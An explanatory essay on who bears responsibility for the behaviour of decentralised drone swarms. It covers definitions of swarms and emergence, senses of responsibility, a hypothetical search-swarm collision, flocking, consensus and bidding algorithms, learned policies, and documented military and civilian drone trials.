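# Responsibility for the Collective Behaviour of Drone Swarms without a Central Controller

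## What is a drone swarm without a central controller?

A drone is an aircraft with no crew on board. Drones range from an inch long to more than 130 feet in wingspan, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Drone Swarm Technologies* (2023). A drone swarm is a group of drones that coordinate among themselves while flying. A swarm is decentralised when no single computer or person decides each drone's movements during the flight. Each drone carries its own copy of a program, which picks the drone's next movement based on its sensor readings and messages from nearby drones.

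Civilian developers hope to use such swarms to fight wildfires and find missing people. Armed forces want them for surveillance, for overwhelming air defences and for attack. Both uses make it hard to assign responsibility for harm. If a pilot steers a single drone into a building, investigators know whom to question first. In a decentralised swarm, each drone's path depends on exchanges with other drones, and the group may cause harm that nobody instructed it to cause.

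The word "swarm" has no agreed definition. *Robotic Swarms* (2020), a brief from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), acknowledges this and sets the minimum at two robots. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) sets it at three drones and counts preprogrammed flight paths as one way of running a swarm. GAO's definition is too broad for questions of responsibility, because it covers groups that differ widely in which people or machines choose where a drone goes next.

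### Local rules and group behaviour

Each drone runs a local rule, or policy, which is a program that turns its own readings and its neighbours' messages into its next action. A neighbour is another drone close enough to sense or to hear by radio. Vásárhelyi, a physicist who has built decentralised swarms and also runs a drone-show company, writes in *Drone swarms* (2026) that the drones often broadcast to whatever is in range and get no acknowledgement, so each has to infer whether its messages arrived. On his account, the operator decides only the "what" of the mission (the area, the thing to look for, perhaps a preferred speed), and the drones work out the "how" among themselves in flight.

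Group behaviour is what the swarm does as a whole, such as staying together, covering an area or crossing a boundary. *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (Vega and Nowzari, 2025) defines it formally, using a few summary numbers called markers, $M$, computed from the positions of all $N$ agents over time, $P(t) = (p_1(t), \dots, p_N(t))$. A group behaviour is a label for a set $\eta$ of marker values, and the group shows the behaviour whenever $M \in \eta$.

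"Milling", or circling, is a group behaviour that can be identified with two markers. The first is the agents' average speed. The second is the difference between the largest and smallest distance from the group's centre, divided by the smallest. The group is milling when the first marker is above zero and the second equals zero, which means the agents are moving in a perfect circle. In one simulation, agents that began in random positions took about 100 seconds to start milling, so a group behaviour can appear partway through a flight. It can also vanish again. For a swarm that searches an area sector by sector, the marker could simply be the number of drones past a boundary line.

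Emergent behaviour is group behaviour that results from the drones' interactions and is not specified in any single drone's rule. Milling, in which agents circle together, can emerge from a very simple rule. Vega and Nowzari describe agents that move forward at constant speed, each with a sensor that detects only whether another agent is in the cone ahead. If there is one, the agent turns one way as sharply as it can. Otherwise, it turns the other way. Under the right conditions the agents end up milling, though nothing in the rule specifies a circle or a group.

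Vega and Nowzari formally distinguish "nominal" from "weak" emergence by what each agent's motion depends on. In nominal emergence, the motion has the form $\dot{p}_i = f_i(p_i, u_i, t)$, where $u_i$ is the agent's own control action. Each agent moves independently of the others, and someone or something outside has arranged them in a pattern. In weak emergence, the motion has the form $\dot{p}_i = f_i(P, u_i, t)$, and each agent responds to the others. Philosophers also discuss "strong" emergence, in which the whole cannot be reduced to its parts at all, but there is little reason to invoke it for robot swarms.

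An onlooker cannot always tell whether the members of a group are coordinating. Six dots moving in a circle might be fixed to one rotating object, following preset paths, or reacting to each other, and their recorded positions would be identical. Vega and Nowzari conclude that a swarm is defined by the process behind its behaviour rather than by its appearance. After an accident, investigators therefore could not determine from video of the flight whether the aircraft were coordinating. They would need the programs and the message logs.

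*Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026) uses a working definition of emergent behaviour that covers any large-scale pattern, or change from one pattern to another, that arises from local perception, decentralised interaction and feedback between the robots and their surroundings. Under this definition, a designer may foresee an emergent behaviour or even build the swarm to produce it, so anyone who claims that the behaviour was unforeseeable has to show that separately. Some researchers instead call a behaviour emergent only if the observer did not expect it. That would be a bad definition for assigning responsibility, because a behaviour would stop being emergent once its designer had seen it in simulation, and a designer who never ran the simulation could claim that more of the swarm's behaviour was emergent than a careful designer could.

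### Three kinds of group that often share the name

The largest groups of drones ever flown are light shows. Guinness World Records credits the Chinese company EHang Egret with flying 22,580 drones at once from a single computer, in Hefei on 3 February 2026 (DroneXL, 2026). In such a show, a ground station fixes each drone's path, usually before take-off. The drones at the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang flew set patterns and did not interact with one another, according to a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article on what the media call swarms. Vega and Nowzari found that engineers tend to see such shows as swarms, while biologists and psychologists insist they are not. By Vega and Nowzari's own checklist, a flock of starlings is a swarm but a light show is not, because the show drones do not choose their actions and they depend on outside direction. If two of them collide, investigators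 can compare the flown paths with the planned ones to see whether a drone left its path or the plan was at fault.

A second kind of group has a pilot for every drone. On 1 June 2025, after about a year and a half of preparation, the Security Service of Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases with small drones hidden in wooden cabins on trucks, in an operation called Spider's Web. *A Brilliant Operation Was Carried Out on Enemy Territory* (2025), President Volodymyr Zelensky's address that evening, put the number at 117 drones, "with a corresponding number of drone operators involved". The operators controlled them from outside Russia through Russian mobile-phone networks, according to *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot, kept each drone steady between commands. Zelensky claimed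 that the attack hit more than forty Russian aircraft. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), which compared video with satellite images, counted 12 destroyed, two damaged and eight possibly damaged.

The attack was closely coordinated through its plan and among the people involved, but none of these accounts describes one drone adjusting its flight to another. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a commentary from a British defence institute, calls the attack "swarm-like", which seems about right.

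In the third arrangement, one drone leads and the others either follow its path or carry out tasks it assigns them, as UNIDIR explains. The drones exchange information in flight, so this is the closest of the three to a decentralised swarm. However, the leader's movements, and whoever or whatever steers it, still determine where the group goes, and losing the leader can leave the others with nothing to follow.

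In *Drones Aren't Swarming Yet*, Bates and Quick (2025) rule out all three as swarms, along with a hundred drones under one person's command. They reserve the term for a group that adapts together with no central controller or designated leader, and they wrote in August 2025 that they had seen no evidence of one anywhere. Both run technology firms, and Bates's sells the kind of distributed software they say is missing, so their claim warrants some caution. Beyond decentralised control, their definition also requires all members to keep a synchronised picture of the situation. Vásárhelyi's team has flown 50 to 100 quadcopters outdoors under decentralised control, which is enough to count as a swarm in the plainer sense.

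Real systems mix these types. The Ukrainian security service told reporters that during Spider's Web some drones lost their signal and used artificial intelligence to continue along a preplanned route. If so, those drones switched mid-flight from having a pilot to following a script, but were never part of a swarm. Vásárhelyi expects hybrids to work best in most practical settings, with drones making decisions locally where that clearly helps, as in last-minute collision avoidance, and a central planner making the rest.

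The type is not always visible in normal operation either. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Conceptualising Agency in Swarms* describes a surveillance group in which each drone has its own strip of ground to map. If one drone fails, its strip stays unmapped in one design, while in another the remaining drones divide it among themselves. Until the failure, the two groups would look the same from the ground. It is therefore more useful to ask who or what chose a particular movement than to ask whether the whole system counts as a swarm.

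### Four senses of responsibility

People who argue over who is responsible for a machine's actions often mean different things by "responsible". *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes these meanings using a scheme that goes back to the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. Four of the meanings matter after an accident.

The broadest sense of responsibility is having caused the harm. Porter and colleagues count an act as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that together were enough to bring the harm about. It need not be the only cause or the main one. Storms, faulty parts and drones can all be causes in this sense.

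People owe an explanation of their reasons when they were a cause of the harm, could in practice have chosen otherwise, and could reasonably have foreseen what would follow. Those reasons may turn out to be good ones. People deserve blame only if they meet all these conditions and also fell short of a moral duty, or of the care and respect that people owe one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the standard example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that they had no reason to expect. They caused the explosion, but it is doubtful that they deserve blame.

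The law determines who owes punishment or payment. In common-law countries, a criminal conviction generally requires a forbidden act together with intention, knowledge or recklessness. A negligence claim requires a duty of care, a breach of it, and harm that the breach caused and the duty was meant to prevent. The law can also require payment from someone who is not to blame, since an employer may have to pay for an employee's wrong.

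When people say that a job comes with responsibilities, they are using the word in a forward-looking sense, which Porter and colleagues call role-responsibility. This sense underlies blame and legal liability. If a duty was missing or badly defined before an accident, everyone involved may have breached no duty.

Porter and colleagues argue that an AI system can be responsible only in the sense that it caused something or has a task to perform. No legal system treats it as a person, and in their view it cannot choose to act differently. They say their scheme might one day have to list swarms of AI systems as a separate kind of actor, but they do not suggest that a swarm could be blamed.

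### Ten drones and a helicopter

Suppose ten drones are searching a valley for a missing person, one sector at a time. All ten run the same local rule. Each drone points its camera at the next sector and broadcasts "clear" if its software finds no aircraft there. Once six drones have reported the sector clear, all ten cross into it.

Six drones must agree before the group acts. This number is the swarm's quorum, and counting reports against it is the swarm's composition rule, the design choice that determines how separate readings combine into one group action. The choice looks sensible because up to five drones can report "clear" by mistake without sending the group across on their own, and up to four cameras can fail altogether without stalling the search.

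Seven of the drones carry the same model of camera. Late in the day, glare from the low sun behind the next sector washes out their images. Their software finds no aircraft in the images, so all seven broadcast "clear". The other three drones have a different camera and don't broadcast "clear". Seven is more than six, so all ten cross. A rescue helicopter working in that sector hits one of them.

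Every drone followed its rule, and no rule included an instruction to enter occupied airspace. Ordinary sensor failure partly explains what happened, since a blinded drone flying alone would have made the same mistake. But the three drones with working cameras would have stayed where they were on their own readings, and they crossed because of the count. No single blinded drone decided the outcome, because the six remaining reports would still have been enough, which makes it awkward to assign each drone a share of the responsibility.

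Several parties contributed to this before the drones took off. The rule designer set the quorum at six and gave a drone with a contrary reading no way to stop the others. The camera maker sold a model that fails in low sun, and may or may not have warned its customers. The integrator, the firm that assembled the drones and their software into a working system, put that model on seven of the ten aircraft, so one patch of glare could mislead a majority. The operator, the person or firm flying the swarm, launched it at that hour with a helicopter in the same valley. In a military search, the commander who ordered the swarm's use would make that decision. An approving authority reviewed the evidence for the system and allowed it to fly. The state wrote the rules that the authority applied or, if the drones were military, deployed the swarm in its own name.

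## By what rules do the drones coordinate?

The drones in the valley settle a single yes-or-no question by counting "clear" reports up to six. They also have to avoid hitting one another, agree on quantities such as a common height, and divide the ground between them. Engineers use flocking rules to move a group together, repeated averaging to agree on a number, and a kind of auction to share out tasks. They can also train a neural network in simulation instead of writing the rule themselves. One swarm may combine several of these methods. In all of them, people fix some things before take-off and leave others to the exchanges between drones, and tracing a movement back to a human choice requires knowing which things people fixed.

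### Flocking

Flocking rules come from computer animation. Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, set out to animate a flock of birds without scripting each bird's path. Every simulated bird, or "boid", got the same three instructions: avoid collisions with nearby flockmates, match their velocity, and stay close to them. Engineers usually read these as repulsion at short range, alignment at middle range and attraction at long range. The simplest version adds the three up:

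$$v_i^{\text{new}} = v_i + a\sum_{d_{ij}<r_0}(r_0-d_{ij})\,\hat{u}_{ij} + b\,(\bar v - v_i) + c\,(\bar p - p_i)$$

Here $v_i$ and $p_i$ are the drone's velocity and position, $\bar v$ and $\bar p$ are the averages for its neighbours, $d_{ij}$ is the distance to neighbour $j$, and $\hat{u}_{ij}$ points away from that neighbour. The designer picks the repulsion distance $r_0$ and the strengths $a$, $b$ and $c$.

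For example, suppose a drone is flying along a line at 6 m/s behind two neighbours, 6 and 34 metres ahead, both flying at 4 m/s. If $r_0$ is 10 metres, $a$ and $b$ are 0.5, and $c$ is 0.1, repulsion from the near neighbour reduces the drone's speed by 2 m/s and alignment reduces it by another 1 m/s. Attraction to the neighbours' average position, 20 metres ahead, increases it by 2 m/s. The new speed is 5 m/s, so the drone is still closing on the near neighbour.

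Reynolds ran into this problem. Adding the urges together worked tolerably in ordinary flight, but opposite urges could cancel just when a boid was heading for a wall. When a boid above a grid of streets could sensibly go either north or east, averaging sent it north-east, into the buildings. Reynolds solved this by ranking the urges in a strict order of priority. He limited each boid's acceleration and allocated it to collision avoidance first, leaving the other urges only what remained. If the drone in the example can change its speed by at most 2 m/s in one step, repulsion uses the whole allowance and the drone slows to 4 m/s. The readings and the three instructions are the same as before, and only the programmer's way of combining them has changed.

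Flocking also depends on each boid having a limited view. When Reynolds made every boid steer towards the centre of the whole flock, scattered boids converged on one point simultaneously. With a local view, a flock can split around an obstacle, because a boid that still has close neighbours does not react when the rest turn away. An operator therefore cannot rely on the three rules alone to keep a swarm together.

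The same three rules are still in use. *Flocking behavior for dynamic and complex swarm structures* (2026) turns them into measurements of how well small quadcopters fly as a group, although the measurements exclude take-off, landing and moving into position.

### Thirty drones outdoors

Reynolds's software had exact positions for every boid. Outdoor drones work with positions that may be two or three metres off and messages that arrive late or not at all, and they need time to brake. Flocking rules that look stable in an ideal simulation tend to oscillate under these conditions, as each drone reacts to where its neighbours were a moment ago. Vásárhelyi, Virágh and colleagues (2018), in *Optimized flocking of autonomous drones in confined environments*, designed a rule for such drones and flew it on 30 quadcopters. Each drone computes a desired velocity on board:

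$$\tilde v_i = \frac{v_i}{|v_i|}\,v^{\text{flock}} + v_i^{\text{rep}} + v_i^{\text{frict}} + v_i^{\text{wall}} + v_i^{\text{obstacle}}$$

The terms keep the drone cruising at a set speed, push it away from close neighbours, align its velocity with theirs, and turn it back from walls and obstacles. A cap then limits their sum. There is no long-range attraction between the drones, so virtual walls, drawn as boundary lines in GPS coordinates, keep them from dispersing.

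The main novelty was in the alignment term. Two drones far apart can safely fly at different velocities, while two close together cannot, because neither can brake instantly. So the rule permits a velocity difference that shrinks with distance along a braking curve. Except very near the stopping point, the curve is

$$D(r) = \sqrt{2\alpha r - \alpha^2/p^2}$$

where $r$ is the distance left to the stopping point, $\alpha$ the preferred deceleration and $p$ a gain that softens the final approach. With $\alpha = 4$ m/s² and $p = 2$ per second, the permitted difference is 6 m/s at 5 metres and 4 m/s at 2.5 metres. If two drones differ by 8 m/s with 5 metres left, the rule works on the excess 2 m/s and ignores the rest.

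The drones broadcast their positions and velocities about eleven times a second over two radios, and close neighbours typically received 40 to 80 per cent of these messages. When messages from a neighbour were missing, each drone's software treated that neighbour as still flying straight ahead.

The rule has 11 adjustable numbers, too many to set by trial and error, so the team used an evolutionary algorithm, which tries many combinations, keeps the best and varies them. It scored each combination on a ten-minute simulation of 100 drones with a one-second message delay. The score was the product of six marks between 0 and 1, covering collisions, wall crossings, shared heading, speed, group size and stragglers, so one very low mark made the whole score low. Each search took 15,000 simulations and two to six days on a supercomputer.

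The best combinations scored 0.92 at 4 m/s and 0.80 at 8 m/s. In 100 repeat simulations the averages were lower, at 0.81 and 0.73, and drones occasionally collided. The search favoured a dense flock because drones share a heading more easily when they are close together, and removing the last few collisions raised the score only slightly. The team therefore strengthened the repulsion by hand before flying the drones, and accepted a looser flock. The search produced the 11 numbers, but people decided what the score would reward and overruled the result where it was not safe enough.

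The 30 drones then flew at 4, 6 and 8 m/s inside virtual squares 200 to 260 metres wide, without colliding. The smallest gaps between drones ranged from about 5 to 15 metres. Vásárhelyi and colleagues used no pilots or ground station to control the flight. In the empty square the flock sometimes shuttled between opposite corners and sometimes circled, though neither pattern is in the rule.

### The group's later flights

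The same Budapest group had flown up to ten drones in 2014, in *Outdoor flocking and formation flight with autonomous aerial robots* (2014). After the flights with 30, it went on to 52. Balázs, Vásárhelyi and Vicsek (2020), in *Adaptive leadership overcomes persistence–responsivity trade-off in flocking*, started from a weakness in plain alignment. In its simplest form, a drone takes the average heading of its neighbourhood, itself included:

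$$\hat v_i(t+\delta t) = \frac{\sum_{j\in N_i} v_j(t)}{\left|\sum_{j\in N_i} v_j(t)\right|}$$

A drone following this rule cannot distinguish a neighbour that turned to avoid a wall from one that a gust pushed sideways. Tuning the flock to react quickly to real turns also makes it wander with the noise, while tuning it to stay steady makes it turn late. The researchers therefore had each drone that has to turn signal its intention by broadcasting a number $w$, which jumps to 1 and then fades. Its neighbours give its heading extra weight in response.

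The effect is large. Suppose a neighbourhood contains seven drones flying at the same speed, six north and one east. A north-flying drone that takes the plain average turns about 9 degrees towards the east. If the east-flying drone is broadcasting $w = 1$, the simplest version of the new rule turns the north-flying drone about 50 degrees. In simulations of 500 drones, the full rule cut the worst crowding in corners from six times the average density to three times. The 52 real drones flew stably at 8 m/s. Balázs and colleagues acknowledge that an error in the signal can do more damage when one drone has so much influence. A false wall warning from a single drone could turn its whole neighbourhood.

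In the group's flight with 100 drones, each drone had its own destination, as in traffic, rather than going the same way as the others, as in a flock. Balázs, Vicsek and colleagues (2023), in *Decentralized traffic management of autonomous drones*, kept the repulsion and alignment terms but replaced the cruising term with a short search. The drone's program starts with the direct course to its destination and looks for neighbours that the drone would soon come too close to. It changes the velocity to avoid the most urgent threat, then checks again, and repeats until no threat remains. This search requires each drone to also broadcast where it is going.

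The drones flew at 6 m/s in two layers 14 metres apart, across a circle 250 metres wide. None collided, but the 97 flight logs the team recovered show that pairs came within the 3-metre danger distance a few times, and as close as 1.5 metres. Balázs and colleagues advise anyone repeating the experiment to set a larger avoidance radius. They also simulated up to 5,000 drones at constant density. Average progress towards the destinations barely changed, but 50 times as many drones produced about 270 times as many dangerous approaches, so the same rule can become riskier for the people underneath as the swarm grows.

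In ABC News' *Data on animal movements help Hungarian researchers create a swarm*, Vásárhelyi said that once the drones had their instructions, the team could switch off the ground control station. After that, people control the drones only through the settings they loaded beforehand, including speeds, boundaries, and avoidance distances and strengths.

Changing one of those numbers can change what the whole group does. *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms* (Verdoucq, Trendafilov and colleagues, 2025) describes flights near Bordeaux in which ten drones followed a rule with two main settings, one for alignment and one for attraction. Each drone responded only to its two most influential neighbours. With alignment at 0.075, the drones stayed in a loose group, pointing in different directions, and at 0.4 they flew in a single column. The effect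 took about five seconds to appear when alignment was raised and about fifteen when it was lowered again. In simulation, 20 drones needed much stronger alignment than ten to become equally orderly, so a value tested for one size of swarm may be wrong for another. The study is better evidence about the rule than about the radio links, because the drones' separate control programs received positions from a ground station and sent commands back through it.

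### Averaging with neighbours

Matching headings is already a form of averaging, and the same method works for any number that drones need to agree on, such as a search height or a target's estimated position. Engineers call it consensus. In every round, each drone moves its own value part of the way towards the values it hears:

$$x_i(t+1) = x_i(t) + \tau\sum_{j\in N_i}\bigl(x_j(t)-x_i(t)\bigr)$$

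Suppose four drones propose search heights of 20, 40, 60 and 80 metres. Radio range links them in a ring, so each hears only two others, and the designer sets the step size $\tau$ to one quarter. In the first round, drone 1 hears 40 and 80. These are 20 and 60 above its own value, a total of 80, so it raises its proposal by a quarter of that total, from 20 to 40.

| Height in metres | Drone 1 | Drone 2 | Drone 3 | Drone 4 |
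|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| Round 1 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Round 2 | 45 | 45 | 55 | 55 |
| Round 3 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 52.5 | 52.5 |

All four values approach 50, the average of the starting heights, although no drone receives messages from the one opposite. From the first round on, the remaining error halves each round. The speed depends on the network. For a fixed network with balanced links, *Tutorial on dynamic average consensus* (2018) shows that the continuous-time version converges exponentially, at a rate no lower than the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the Laplacian, a matrix that records which drones receive messages from which (made symmetric if some links run one way). For this ring the eigenvalue is 2, so a step of one quarter multiplies the error by $1 - 2/4$, or one half.

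The drones may not converge if the step size $\tau$ is too large. *Fuzzy Consensus and Synchronization* (2011) gives a limit below which they do. In this ring, where each drone has two neighbours, the limit is one half. If $\tau$ is exactly one half, the four heights become 60, 40, 60, 40, then 40, 60, 40, 60, and keep alternating for ever. Each drone takes the average of its neighbours' heights and gives no weight to its own last value, which breaks a condition that *Geometric Bounds for Convergence Rates of Averaging Algorithms* (2020) sets for agreement in a changing network.

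The drones must also be connected, but not all at the same time. *Efficient Information Aggregation Strategies for Distributed Control and Signal Processing* (2010) requires that, within a fixed number of rounds, the combined links provide a path from every drone to every other. Drones that drift in and out of radio range can meet this condition.

Drones can agree on a value that is not the average of their starting values. For a fixed network, *Convergence Speed in Distributed Consensus and Control* gives the general result as a weighted average of the starting values, $\sum_i \pi_i x_i(0)$, in which some drones may count for more than others. If drone 4's receiver fails while its transmitter keeps working, it stays at 80 and the other three gradually climb to 80. This still counts as consensus. *Fuzzy Consensus and Synchronization* requires only that information can spread from some drone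 to all the rest, and *Optimum k-Nearest Neighbors for Heading Synchronization on a Swarm of UAVs* gives the same condition for formations of small aircraft. Reaching the true average requires two-way or otherwise balanced links. Lost messages also disturb that balance. When two drones average with each other, their total stays the same only if both update, so a swarm with radios like those of the 30 quadcopters might agree on a number slightly off the average.

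Averaging alone would not have saved the helicopter in the valley. If each drone starts at 1 when its software finds the next sector clear and at 0 otherwise, then with seven blinded drones at 1 and three at 0, all ten settle near 0.7. If the designer lets the group cross at 0.6, it crosses, as it did with the count of six. At 0.75 it would have stayed put. Averaging also hides disagreement, because a final value of 0.7 does not show whether three drones found no clear sector or all ten were fairly confident. The designer specifies the averaging formula, and a person sets the step size and the threshold for acting, but the drones' exchanges produce the number that is compared with that threshold.

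### Bidding for tasks

To divide up work, the drones need to settle who does what. They can't do this by averaging, because there is no useful midpoint between searching the north sector and searching the south one. Sometimes a simple comparison is enough. In the traffic flights of Balázs and colleagues, if two drones were heading for nearly the same point, the one closer to its destination went ahead and the other queued.

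For longer lists of tasks, Han-Lim Choi, Luc Brunet and Jonathan How published the consensus-based bundle algorithm in 2009. It works like an auction without an auctioneer. Each drone first builds a bundle, an ordered list of tasks that it wants. Its bid for a task $j$ is the amount that the task would add to the score of its planned route:

$$c_{ij} = \max_n S_i(p_i \oplus_n j) - S_i(p_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is the route so far, $S_i$ is the function that scores a route, and $p_i \oplus_n j$ is the same route with task $j$ inserted at position $n$. The drones then exchange the highest bids they know of and the names of the bidders. A drone that finds a higher bid for one of its tasks gives up that task and every task it added afterwards, because it calculated those later bids for a route it will no longer fly.

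Suppose drone A bids 9 for the north sector and then 4 for adding the south, while drone B bids 7 and then 5. When they exchange lists of bids, B drops the north because A's 9 beats its 7. B also drops the south, since its bid of 5 assumed that it would arrive from the north. A drops the south as well, because B's 5 beats its 4. On the second pass, B calculates that flying directly to the south is worth 6 and bids that, which A cannot beat. After one more exchange, both lists give the north to A and the south to B.

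Choi, Brunet and How proved that the drones reach an assignment without conflicts if taking on one task never makes another more valuable to a drone. The network also has to stay connected enough for the bids to spread. If A and B lose contact before their first exchange, both fly north.

The designer specifies the scoring function, the rule for releasing tasks and a way of breaking ties. A person sets the maximum length of a bundle and the relative weights of factors such as distance, battery charge and urgency. The exchange of bids then determines which drone goes where. This method is more vulnerable to a single error than averaging is, because the highest bid wins outright, whereas one bad reading among ten shifts an average only a little. If B bids 20 because its software underestimates the distance to the north sector, B gets the job despite A's correct bid.

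### Learned policies

Engineers write the rules for flocking, averaging and bidding themselves, and can point to the line of code that made a drone turn. They can instead train a neural network to map sensor readings to flight commands. *Vision-and-Language Navigation for UAVs* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of drones that follow instructions in ordinary language, contrasts such end-to-end policies with older systems that handled mapping, route planning and flight control in separate stages. The older systems were easier to interpret but adapted poorly to changing surroundings.

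Training adjusts the network to increase its expected total reward:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\right]$$

The policy $\pi$ chooses action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$ and earns reward $R$. The discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and the last term encourages the policy to try varied actions. Engineers commonly train a swarm by running many copies of the policy together in one simulation, where the training program has access to every drone's position and rewards the group as a whole. They then load a copy onto each drone, which chooses its actions using only its own sensors and its neighbours' messages.

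Engineers who set the reward and the discount choose how much collision risk a drone should accept to save time, perhaps without thinking of it that way. Suppose the reward deducts one point for each second of a search and 100 points for a collision. Ignoring the discount, a manoeuvre that saves 20 seconds is then worth making if the chance of a collision is below 20 per cent. With a penalty of 1,000 points, the limit falls to 2 per cent. The discount reduces the weight of later collisions. If a drone makes ten decisions a second and $\gamma$ is 0.99, a collision thirty seconds ahead counts for only about 5 per cent as much as an immediate one.

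What comes out of training is a long list of weights. A toy network with two internal units shows why it does not read like a list of rules. Let $L$ and $R$ be the gaps in metres to the neighbours on the left and right:

$$h_1=\max(0,\;0.6L-0.8R+1),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\;-0.5L+0.3R+2)$$

$$\text{turn}=1.5h_1-2h_2$$

A positive result means a left turn in degrees. With 10 metres on the left and 6 on the right, the drone turns 3.3 degrees left, away from the closer neighbour. With 5 on the left and 6 on the right, it turns 2.6 degrees right. In both cases it steers towards the larger gap. But with 6 metres on each side, it still turns 1.6 degrees right. Nobody asked for this turn, and it is easy to miss without trying those exact values.

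A reader can work through all the cases for a network with two units. A modest network with 20 inputs, two layers of 64 units and three outputs has 5,699 weights. Each of its 128 units can be active or inactive, and each pattern of activity has its own formula. There could be up to $2^{128}$ patterns, more than $10^{38}$, although far fewer would occur in flight. Each of the 11 numbers in the 2018 flocking rule has a meaning, such as the distance at which repulsion starts, but a single weight in this network usually has no meaning on its own because its effect depends on the other weights. Engineers can run the policy on many inputs and describe what it tends to do, but the drone computes its actions from the weights, not from that description.

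A swarm's behaviour can be hard to predict even when its rules are easy to read. In *Agent-Based Emulation for Deploying Robot Swarm Behaviors*, Vega, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested the two-line rule for milling, or circling, on ground robots, and only five of nine physical trials matched the simulator's predictions. With a learned policy, investigators face the same difficulty and also have no short, readable rule to examine.

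There is less published evidence on learned drone swarms than on flocking. Chen and colleagues still list swarm coordination among the areas for future research, though they include some early systems such as TACOS and SwarmVLM. In TACOS, a language model splits up a job and learned policies carry out the parts. SwarmVLM tunes parameters in real time using a model that interprets images and text. In a system like SwarmVLM, the settings an engineer loaded before take-off may have changed by the time two drones collide, so investigators would also need a log of every change the model made.

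## What have armed forces and civilian operators flown?

The Budapest researchers published the rule their drones followed, the settings they loaded and the near misses. Armed forces and manufacturers seldom publish that much. Most public information about their swarms comes from press releases, demonstration videos and interviews with people who sell the software. These sources usually make clear how many drones flew, but are much less clear about which decisions the drones made among themselves.

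### American trials, 2016 to 2021

In October 2016, three F/A-18 fighter jets released 103 small Perdix drones over China Lake, California. Each drone weighed 290 grams and had a wingspan of about 30 centimetres. The Pentagon office behind the test, the Strategic Capabilities Office, had first dropped them from a fighter in 2014 and had flown a group of 20 in Alaska in 2015. According to the office's *Perdix Fact Sheet*, an operator calls a "play", such as surveilling a field, and the drones work out how to run it. They have no leader, and each communicates with all the others.

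The office says operators can predict what the swarm will do because the drones cannot change the play. This gives only limited assurance, since the ten drones in the valley never changed their task either and still flew into a helicopter.

The Department of Defense announced that the 103 Perdix drones had shown collective decision-making, adaptive formation flying and "self-healing". The office's director called them "a collective organism, sharing one distributed brain". Neither document gives the decision rule, the share of messages that got through or the distances between drones. Perdix was probably decentralised, but the evidence comes from the people who built and promoted it.

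The trials run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, are better documented. Its OFFSET programme, which began in 2017, aimed to give small infantry units large teams of air and ground robots for use in cities. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) gives a combined total of more than 300 robots from two contractors for the last trial, held in a mock town at Fort Campbell. One user commanded 174 of Northrop Grumman's robots. Raytheon's single operator controlled 130 real drones and 30 simulated ones, according to C4ISRNet's *Contractors demonstrate single-user drone swarm at DARPA experiment*.

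In *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), Northrop engineers Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues describe how their half worked. The 174 robots comprised 84 aircraft and 90 ground vehicles. The user drew a symbol on a map to order a tactic, such as scanning a building. Software on the ground broke the tactic into jobs and announced them, and each robot replied with a bid based on its distance, battery charge and condition. The ground software then picked the winners, whereas in the consensus-based bundle algorithm drones compare bids with one another. Taranta and colleagues write that "multi-robot system" is a more accurate name than "swarm".

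At an earlier trial at Fort Benning, Heron Systems had replaced this central auction with a decentralised one. Robots out of contact with the command software could still take on tasks, as long as they could reach other robots. The same system could therefore assign work centrally or in a decentralised way, depending on which software module the engineers had loaded. After an accident, an investigator would need to know which module was running.

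Raytheon's team built CCAST, a system with a fleet of 139 aircraft and 44 ground vehicles. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023) describes a central program, the dispatcher, that gave each task to the nearest suitable vehicles unless the human commander had already chosen some. Surveying a building, for instance, required four drones for the sides and a fifth for the roof. Each drone then planned its own route on board. The planning method was partly random, so drones with similar tasks could take different routes.

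The drones sent their positions over a mobile-phone network to the dispatcher, which relayed them to the other drones. Taranta and colleagues point out that two neighbouring drones could exchange data only if both were connected to the base station, and that buildings often blocked the signal. A drone could therefore be choosing its own route without receiving the position of the one next to it.

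The phrase "single operator" also leaves out many people. At Fort Campbell, Northrop's team had a commander who set the objectives and an operator who turned them into tactics. An engineer monitored the robots' condition and the network, and a field officer handled launch, recovery and safety. Eight or nine field staff and a network specialist brought the total to 13 or 14 people, several of whom could have made a mistake that contributed to a crash.

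### Demonstrations since 2025

Sweden presented a ten-drone system in January 2025. *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) describes a video in which ten quadcopters take off and send back pictures of snowy forest. Saab, the Swedish aerospace company, helped write the control software but did not supply the drones. A spokesperson said that one operator can assign tasks to one or more swarms, for example from a mobile phone, and that drones in a swarm can carry different sensors and payloads. The video does not show whether the drones coordinate with one another, because preset paths can look the same as coordination, as Vega and Nowzari noted.

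The American firm Auterion makes software that lets drones from different manufacturers work together. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian-language retelling of a Bloomberg reporter's visit, describes five Auterion quadcopters attacking a drivable Cold War tank on a farm in Maryland. The drones flew in a V. The operator selected five patches of the tank on the lead drone's camera feed, lifted a safety cover and pressed one button. Each drone locked on to its own patch and flew the last 200 metres without further commands. The drones carried chalk instead of explosives and hit the tank's side one after another.

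A person therefore chose the target and all five aim points. The drones steered themselves, and some mechanism must have kept them in formation and spaced out their arrivals, but nothing in the account suggests that they divided the aim points among themselves. If one had struck a bystander beside the tank, investigators would first check the operator's selection and that drone's tracking.

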